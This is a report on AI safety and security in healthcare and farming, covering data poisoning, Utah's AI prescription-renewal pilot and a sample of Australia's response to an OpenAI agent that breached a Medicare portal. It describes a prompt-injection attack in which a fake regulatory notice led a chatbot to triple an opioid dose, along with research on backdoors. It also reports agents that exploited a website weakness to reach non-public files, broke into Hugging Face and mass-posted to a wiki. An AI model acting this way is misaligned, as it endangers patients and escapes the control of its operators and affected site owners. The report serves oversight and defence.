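Developers can screen training data before they use it. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, filters that look for unusual words or use another language model to judge each example stopped standard poisoning attacks. None of the 11 defences they tested reliably stopped an attack they had designed themselves, even when the defenders knew how it worked. Screening should therefore catch careless attackers, but a dataset that passes may still be poisoned. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents that stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose were generally more effective than ones that imitated a conversation with an AI system, and contained less for a filter to recognise.

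Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either. It weakened the language-switching backdoor in the 2025 study, but the backdoors in the agents built by Hu and colleagues persisted through three stages of clean training.

Auditors can also question a finished model to look for suspicious behaviour. Draganov and colleagues found that such audits sometimes detected their attack but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Anthropic argues that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and defenders can then examine both the data and the model. Regulators do not generally require these examinations. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the hospital analysis, found that standard checks before a medical product goes on sale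 focus on overall accuracy and do not require tests against attacks.

Abtahi proposes that hospitals run several different models and have staff investigate cases where the models disagree. Comparing a new version of a model with older ones could also reveal poison that entered during an update. The article describes this system, MEDLEY, as unvalidated and does not assess its cost or clinical feasibility. The system would also miss poison that all the models share, which is a real possibility if their developers trained them on the same web pages.

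When a model can act as well as give advice, a hospital can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents only the access they need and requiring a person to confirm high-risk operations, but they did not test these measures against their own attack. A hospital could apply them by letting an agent draft a prescription but not send it, although the clinician who approves the draft would still have to notice a wrong drug or dose.

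## A chatbot that renews prescriptions

In Utah, an AI system already drafts prescription renewals for doctors to approve, and the state plans to let it send them to pharmacies on its own if it proves safe. The system belongs to Doctronic, a start-up that also runs a telehealth clinic and a free public chatbot. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the pilot began in December 2025 and calls it the first known US effort to rely solely on AI for renewals. In January 2026, the security firm Mindgard manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Mindgard did not test the renewal system, so the evidence about that system's security is indirect. The evidence about its safety comes from real patients, though doctors have checked every renewal.

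### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for the chatbot. Despite its title, this is the version the state and the company signed in October 2025, for 12 months. It allows the AI to renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. The list still includes some drugs that must be used carefully, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

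A patient proves their identity through an outside verification company, then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a prescription data network. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It must pass the case to a doctor if answers conflict, the case is complex or something suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

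For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards. Doctors then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Suppose one renewal in 500 contained a serious error. A review of 250 renewals would have a 39% chance of including at least one such error, and a review of all 1,250 would have a 92% chance. The second phase is therefore important for finding rare errors, although some patients may have taken the drug by then. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, which conflicts with the agreement. Doctors would then have reviewed about 350 renewals by the end of the phase, with about a 50% chance that at least one contained a serious error.

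There was little evidence from before the launch. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure came from a study that the company's founders helped write and that did not test renewals. Renewal depends on whether a long-term treatment is still suitable, which may not be apparent from how the patient feels.

### What the state requires on security and reporting

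The agreement's security terms mostly concern patient data. Doctronic must encrypt records, restrict access to them, separate test systems from live ones and check that nobody has altered its software. It must also update its protections as new threats emerge. Doctronic promises in its safety plan that a second language model will review every conversation. The agreement does not mention prompt injection, and it does not require an outside firm to attack the system before patients use it.

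Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, and how often doctors agreed. It must also pass on complaints and any patient harm it learns of. The reporting requirements don't specifically include attempts to manipulate the system. An attack that leads to a believable but unwise renewal could therefore appear in the reports as an ordinary approval.

In return, the state agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for these renewals. It also shielded the doctor named on a renewal from discipline for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor does not deal with the patient directly. Patients can still sue, but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The company had bought malpractice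 insurance that covers the AI to the standard expected of a doctor.

### What Mindgard found

Mindgard's researchers got the public chatbot to reveal parts of its hidden instructions and its knowledge cutoff date. They then gave it a fake regulatory notice that appeared to be from after that date. The chatbot accepted the notice and tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, an opioid, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. Other false updates led it to claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and to treat methamphetamine as an unrestricted medicine.

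An attacker could also get altered content into the medical summary that the chatbot writes. This could be more serious than a bad answer on the screen, because Doctronic's public service offers patients a video visit with a doctor after the chat, and a doctor who starts from a false summary has to notice the error while treating the patient.

Mindgard wrote to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the problem was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it intended to publish, but Doctronic closed that ticket too.

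Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that the Utah system is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested, and that no Doctronic program can prescribe controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* reports that he also said the manipulation affected a single session and changed nothing for other users. The state's AI office said that the findings did not reflect the pilot system, and that the office had known of such risks before the launch.

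Mindgard sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so it gains business when companies worry about them. An independent repeat of its test would therefore be useful, but Doctronic did not deny that the chatbot had produced the unsafe text. Both companies described the weakness as common to language models.

### Why a language model obeys text it should only read

Before a chatbot answers, software combines the model's input into one sequence of text. The developer's instructions come first, and might require the model to follow a particular medical guideline. The user's messages come next, along with the contents of any document the model has looked up. The model then generates its reply piece by piece, and any part of the sequence can influence each piece.

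Developers mark where the instructions end and the user's words begin, and they train models to give the instructions priority. But the model learns that priority as a tendency from examples, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the user's section from acting as a command. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that language models cannot inherently distinguish data from instructions.

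A conventional pharmacy program can keep commands separate from data. If someone types a command into the box for a patient's name, a well-built program stores it as a name and never carries it out. A language model can't rely on such a box, because it is useful only if ordinary sentences can change what it does. If a patient writes "I had a stroke last month," the model should change its answer. It should not do so when a patient writes that the rules on strokes have changed, but both statements reach it as sentences in the same stream of text. The claim about the rules is especially hard to reject if it describes something that supposedly happened after the model's training ended.

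In Mindgard's test, the attacker was the person typing. If a third party hides the text instead, the patient becomes the victim and may see nothing unusual. Neither attack requires access to the model's training data, unlike the poisoning of training text described earlier.

### What the test means for the pilot

The pilot's strongest defences are outside the language model. Pavelle says that the system takes drugs from the patient's records, compares doses with external databases and can renew only drugs on the approved list. If ordinary software enforces those limits, a user cannot add OxyContin to the list by persuading the chatbot, and the most alarming result of Mindgard's test has no direct equivalent in the pilot.

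Those limits control which drug a patient receives and how much. They are a weaker check on whether the patient should still be taking it, because much of the information needed to judge this comes from the conversation. A patient could deny having side effects or claim to have had a blood test without any technical skill. Prompt injection might also make the model skip a question or ignore a warning sign, but Mindgard did not test this on the pilot. The second language model that reviews conversations may not catch the injection, since it has to read the same planted text.

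Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) raises the concern that patients with addictions could manipulate the system. Excluding controlled substances removes most of the incentive to do so. Pavelle added that he doubted there was "a large black market for statins" (cholesterol drugs). But someone may want an unsuitable renewal for reasons other than resale. For example, a patient taking apixaban who has missed a kidney test may want a renewal without a clinic visit, even though declining kidney function can make the usual dose dangerous.

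Mindgard acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed, so its test cannot show how often an attack on the pilot would succeed. Doctronic's handling of the warning is more relevant to the pilot, because a company that closes a security report while researchers can still reproduce the flaw might do the same with a report about the renewal system. Pavelle said that Doctronic runs its own ongoing adversarial tests, but neither he nor the state cited an outside security test of the pilot system in their replies.

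### Attacks in 216 simulated consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, is the broadest experiment on this kind of attack in medicine. The researchers ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They planted text in half of the conversations and used the rest as controls. The 12 scenarios ranged from unnecessary supplements to opioids and drugs that cause birth defects, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman.

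The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). The OpenAI and Google models failed every time, and Anthropic's failed in 30 of 36. The effect persisted later in 75 of the 108 conversations, so a patient who asked a follow-up question would often have received more bad advice.

The 108 results under attack come from only 12 medical scenarios, each run three times per model, so the 94.4% success rate does not estimate how often attacks would succeed across medicine. The models were also small ones, which companies choose for their low cost. In an additional test of larger models, the attack worked in all five attempts on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 50%. Developers have since released newer models.

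The researchers also attacked models rather than a finished medical product, which might have an approved drug list or a doctor's review. Their attacker could add text to a patient's messages without the patient knowing, perhaps through malicious software in a web browser. Such an attack is possible, but someone with that much control over the browser could also steal passwords or display false advice without involving the model. A 2026 review of robustness tests found that few resembled plausible clinical situations. A more realistic test of a renewal system would include out-of-date labels, photographs that contain planted text, and patients who leave out information.

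### When nobody is attacking

Health chatbots can also give dangerous advice to people who use them honestly. The clearest evidence concerns triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Renewal systems also have to judge urgency, because a patient who asks for more heart tablets may mention a symptom that needs treatment the same day.

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. They took 60 cases written by doctors, varied details such as the patient's sex and what relatives said about the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. The chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients who had a dangerous complication of diabetes or whose breathing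 was beginning to fail to see a doctor within one or two days. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to recommend less urgent care when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

Written cases leave out much of what happens when people use a chatbot. In a randomised study, also published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 members of the public what to do in medical scenarios. Each person used either one of three language models or their usual sources of information. Working alone from the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important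 details and did not always pick the best suggestion from the model's answer.

The models in the Oxford study, including GPT-4o, are now old, but better medical knowledge would not fully solve the problem of patients not knowing what to mention. Doctronic's fixed list of questions should help. The problem is also a reason for caution about judging the system by how often it agrees with doctors, if those doctors read only the information the chatbot collected.

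### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that at each renewal a clinician needs to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

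The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It also said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The first argument is sound for phase one, but it does not address the board's concern about later phases, in which most renewals would go out without a doctor's prior approval.

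Much of the disagreement is about what happens in an ordinary renewal. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew drugs without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions could be an improvement. Patients who face delays in getting a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. But as the Stanford summary points out, doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, and a quick online renewal removes that opportunity. Comparing the AI's decisions with a doctor's would not detect a disease that was missed because the patient never came in.

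People also disagree about who should supervise such a system. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a commerce department whose AI office must encourage innovation has different incentives from a regulator responsible for patient safety. The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

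### Results so far

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Because doctors approved every renewal, the absence of incidents is better evidence of the combined process's safety than of the AI's.

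In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on. The state's AI office described that caution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

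The results also include a higher figure: either the first or a second doctor found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had asked for more information. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but not lower it, and any renewal the first doctor wrongly accepted still counted as a success. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

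The state has since responded to several of these criticisms. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, describes an independent evaluation, stronger requirements on health records and continuity of care, clearer terms on liability, and the removal of one drug from the list. By November 2026 the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after its public launch, so the published results do not cover renewals that the AI sent on its own.

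Utah has gone further with other companies. Since October, Nolla Health's AI has been choosing acne creams and gels for patients who have no existing prescription. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

A second renewal service, from August AI, will also start with clinicians reviewing renewals before they are issued. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the service checks each request against Surescripts. Doctronic uses the same network, so an outdated entry could give both systems wrong information about the same patient, even if their language models are unrelated.

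## An AI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a live website run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the agency on 10 September. The evidence so far suggests that the breach exposed no patient's records. Utah chose to work with Doctronic and could limit which drugs its AI renewed, but Services Australia had no such control over OpenAI's agent.

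### What the agent was looking for

OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the 'best'*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the question was part of an internal test.

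Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the incident using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregated data. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent exploited a weakness in the public interface and reached internal files without an account or password. It also created a small test file on the server.

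OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Its email to the agency also mentioned parts of program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no indication that it had accessed personal information. These assurances are more credible because the portal does not hold individual patients' data.

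In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had also used three other government websites, but only as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). But OpenAI later said its agents had come across an unprotected access key linked to a health reporting system in Victoria, and had obtained aggregate survey figures and details of the system's configuration, TechRadar reports. By early October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

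### Twelve weeks from breach to warning

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing past "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July, and it was looking for similar behaviour. OpenAI says the agents in that test were operating under reduced safeguards. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the next day.

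OpenAI waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, and it used an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, rated the incident's impact as "low" and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

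The weakness required no password, so other intruders could have used it while the portal was online. The portal stayed online for 35 days after OpenAI's discovery, and OpenAI waited 30 of those days before sending the email. If it had sent the email on 12 August and the agency had acted as quickly as it did, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the response "was not good enough" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said the company had wanted more facts before contacting those affected, and had learned that it was better to warn them with partial information. Waiting can be sensible before a public announcement, which might draw attackers to a flaw that is still open, but it is much harder to justify before privately warning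 a website's owner, who can check the facts and close the site.

OpenAI had also been slow to disclose an earlier incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged it the day after the researchers published their report, and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

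By 18 September, OpenAI had set time limits for publishing incidents, according to news reports quoted in the tabled emails. The limit was six business days for incidents that were "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the longer limit would have ended on 28 August, nearly two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But neither limit covers an incident that OpenAI decides needs a longer investigation.

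Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at the rival developer Anthropic, told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities within days. Anthropic reported that it had searched its records and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, but no one else has reported on that search.

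### What Australia plans to require

The parliamentary committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and immediately reviewing the protections for government data, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its agencies. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

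The recommendation on reporting is weaker than some of the announcements suggest. It advises the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The deadline is still unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a company facing prosecution would have a reason to keep quiet about a breach that its victim had not noticed.

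The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot check its account of the breach or Marles' statement that the review found "really good cybersecurity protections". Federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Exposure to an AI system that nobody at the agency chose

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can test it on its own patients, change the threshold or switch it off, but Services Australia had no such control over OpenAI's agent. The breach was a safety failure at OpenAI, whose system did something the company had not intended, and a security failure at Services Australia, whose portal did not keep the agent out. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

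The agency therefore depended on a developer it had no agreement with about testing or warnings. Medical device manufacturers must report certain incidents to the FDA, and some operators of Australian critical infrastructure must report cyberattacks. Australia had no comparable scheme for AI developers when the breach occurred.

The number of tests that developers run adds to the risk, because a behaviour too rare to show up in a large test can still affect many outsiders when a company runs its agents billions of times. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. If its review covered two billion runs and a different run affected each organisation, only about one run in 20 million would have caused an incident, and a check of one million runs would have about a 5% chance of including any. The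 true rate could be different, since one run can affect several organisations and OpenAI was still searching its records.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that tests should examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they complete it (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). A test that checked only the final figure for spending on skin medicines could have counted the Medicare run as a success.

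### The ordinary security measures that applied

Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", and a human intruder could have exploited the same weakness. The portal was old, and after the breach the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

Official advice already covers such systems. *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, a Protective Security Policy Framework advisory for Australian government bodies, warns that advanced AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities, legacy systems and poor security habits. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes the advisory as saying that agencies do not need the most advanced AI to protect themselves. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends removing unnecessary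 services, applying security updates and replacing or isolating old technology.

Penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, helped confirm the flaw in September and might have found it earlier. An alert for unexpected files on the server might also have revealed the breach in June. Stronger passwords would have made no difference, because the agent did not need a password. Updates from a software supplier might not have helped either. Services Australia formed a team to fix "coding vulnerabilities" in the statistics service, which suggests that the flaw was in the service's own code.

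Isolation seems to have worked. The portal was separate from the main Medicare system, and the government found no wider compromise.

Services Australia was partly to blame for the slow response. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but staff checked the inbox for outside warnings only once a day. In 2024, the national audit office, ANAO, had judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTechReview's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to the 10 recommendations ANAO made to it.

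### Has AI changed the threat to hospitals and food companies?

Researchers measure a model's hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for the model to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. According to OpenAI, the model tried to make a server inside the simulation reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI judged the behaviour unsanctioned because it involved real outside services and the task did not require it.

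AISI discovered the activity after its monitoring detected an unusual data transfer. Services Australia had no such warning in June. The test is evidence that a model can take unapproved steps beyond a simulation, but it does not show how often a model could break into a working hospital, which may have staff who notice an intruder, or old equipment that is easier to attack than anything in the simulation.

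Claims about the speed of attacks are harder to assess. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The government advisory, as iTnews reports it, describes attack timelines shrinking from days to hours. The two claims probably measure different things, because one starts from years and the other from days.

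The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, says criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities at greater scale. It issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in the past year, an 80% rise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*. These warnings are not a count of AI-assisted attacks, and better detection could account for some of the increase, as with the reports about TruDi. The directorate also named the unintended actions of AI agents as a new threat.

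Claims about hospitals are mostly about what may happen. In an interview for CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, assistant minister Matt Thistlethwaite said that attacks that once required weeks of coding now take seconds or minutes. CNA reports that he is concerned about hospitals, but he did not cite one that attackers had breached with AI's help.

Health and food companies were attractive targets before today's AI agents existed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a 2022 breach at the health insurer Medibank that affected about 9.7 million people, and a 2024 attack on the electronic prescription service MediSecure that exposed the information of around 12.9 million people. It also lists a 2022 breach, through a compromised login, at an online retailer owned mostly by Woolworths, Australia's biggest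 grocer. The article does not attribute any of these breaches to AI.

There is firmer evidence that AI can find serious flaws in software that many organisations share. In October 2026, security researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Several Australian government sites went offline while staff urgently repaired them. The researchers wanted the flaws fixed, but an attacker with a similar model could search the same code. A hospital's booking page, a food company's ordering system and a website that controls connected farm machinery could all depend on PHP, so one flaw could expose all three on the same day.

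## AI monsoon forecasts sent to 38 million farmers

Farms that share no software can still fail together if enough farmers act on the same advice. In the summer of 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon rains to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts could mislead farmers through ordinary error, which would be a safety failure, or because someone tampered with the weather data, which would be a security failure. Researchers have measured the forecasts' accuracy in real use, but they have demonstrated tampering only in simulations and on other models.

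### Why the start of the rains matters

Much of Indian farming relies on a single rainy season of about four months. A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, and one who waits too long wastes part of the season. The expected start of the rains also affects which crop farmers grow, how much they spend on it, and whether they plant at all or look for work in a city.

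Farmers had little local information about when the monsoon would arrive. The India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the southern tip of the country. But that date has little correlation with the start of the rains elsewhere, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). The IMD's forecasts of the monsoon's progress across the country covered only the next one to three days.

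The 2025 programme defined the start of the monsoon, or onset, by what a crop needs. Onset is the first day of a five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that area. The next 30 days must not include a ten-day period with less than 5 mm of rain. The spell must also come after the monsoon has reached Kerala, because farmers in focus groups did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon.

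### How the forecast combined AI with past records

The forecasting system starts from what a farmer could already expect. It turns 124 years of rain-gauge records into a probability for each possible onset date, then updates those probabilities as the season passes without rain:

probability of onset next week, if none so far = (historical probability for next week) / (historical probability for all remaining dates)

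The "evolving-expectations" model by Aitken and colleagues updates the historical probability of monsoon onset when the rains have not yet started. In one area at about 18°N, the historical records alone give a 9% probability of onset in the week after 26 June. If the rains have not started by 26 June, the probability rises to 42%. These figures imply that onset comes after 26 June in only about 21% of years.

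Two AI weather models supply the rest of the information. Google's NeuralGCM combines physical equations for atmospheric motion with neural networks for processes too small to calculate directly. AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), learned entirely from past weather data. Both predict daily rainfall, but not reliably far enough ahead to apply the full definition of onset. Because of the rule about later dry spells, confirming an onset 15 days away would require a 45-day rainfall forecast.

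A statistical model combines the three sources to estimate the probability that onset will come in the first, second, third or fourth week, or later. It learns from past seasons how much weight to give each source at each lead time. When the AI models predict a wet spell, the probability of onset rises sharply if the rains often start at that time of year. It rises less earlier in the season, when a dry period is more likely to follow.

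### Which models passed the test

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models and one physics-based model on past monsoons, going back to 1965 for most of the AI models. It used a simpler definition of onset, the first wet spell after 2 June, and compared each model's forecasts with the average historical onset date. Most models beat that average up to 15 days ahead, typically by about two days, but most were no better at 16 to 30 days.

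No model was best on every measure, so practical considerations helped narrow the choice to NeuralGCM and AIFS. The researchers could not run FuXi-S2S in real time, and GraphCast had too little skill several weeks ahead. In some years, FuXi failed to predict any onset. GenCast, another Google model, performed well but needed roughly 100 times as much computing as the others, which was too much to test it on enough past seasons.

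The 2025 season was a demanding test because the monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks. The table shows how the two models did in the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India, before any blending. False alarms include forecasts that missed the actual onset date by more than three days, or by more than five days for the longer forecasts.

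| 2025 season | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |

The historical average is an easy benchmark to beat because it doesn't account for what farmers have already seen that season. If the average date has passed and the fields are still dry, a farmer knows that the rains are yet to come. Aitken and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with their evolving-expectations model. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each week's forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains started that week, 0 if not). A lower score is better.

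In the 2000 to 2024 seasons, the blend's forecasts one week ahead scored about 25% better than the historical average, but only about 15% better than evolving expectations. The advantage over evolving expectations shrank for forecasts further ahead and lasted up to four weeks. In the 1965 to 1978 seasons, it lasted up to three weeks.

The AI models alone did not pass this harder test. NeuralGCM was overconfident, and even after the researchers corrected its probabilities, its forecasts for more than a week ahead did not reliably improve on what farmers already knew. Sending farmers its unblended forecasts could have left them with worse information than they had before. The case for the programme therefore depends on the blended forecasts and on comparing them with what farmers already know, a baseline that many evaluations of weather models leave out.

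The historical scores may somewhat overstate the AI models' accuracy, since both models had trained on many of the test years. Masiwal and colleagues found no evidence that the models did better in those years. The 2025 forecasts avoid this problem because the researchers published each one as they produced it, but they cover only one monsoon.

### From probabilities to text messages

The ministry sent weekly updates by text message, and the state of Odisha reached nearly a million more farmers with voice messages. Precision Development (2025), a non-profit that advises small farmers, designed the messages and tested several rounds of wording with farmers.

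The forecasts gave probabilities because the ministry could not know what each farmer stood to lose. A 30% chance that the first rains will not last may be too risky for a family that lives off one field, but acceptable to a family that also earns a wage. A message telling everyone to wait, or everyone to sow, would suit only one of these families.

Delivery was less reliable than the model. Each forecast covered a square of two degrees latitude by two degrees longitude, roughly 200 km across. In seven squares, the rains had started by the agricultural definition before any forecast went out, and in five more a forecast went out one to three days after the start. Aitken and colleagues excluded these late forecasts from their accuracy figures. This is reasonable for judging the model, but forecasts that arrived after the rains had begun did not help farmers.

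### Did farmers benefit?

The best evidence that such forecasts are useful comes from trials that predate the programme. Aitken and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which farmers who received weather forecasts changed their decisions. In one of these, University of Chicago researchers gave a local monsoon forecast to about 250 Indian villages. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, which led the evaluation of models for the 2025 programme, reports that farmers there used the forecast to match their decisions to the coming season.

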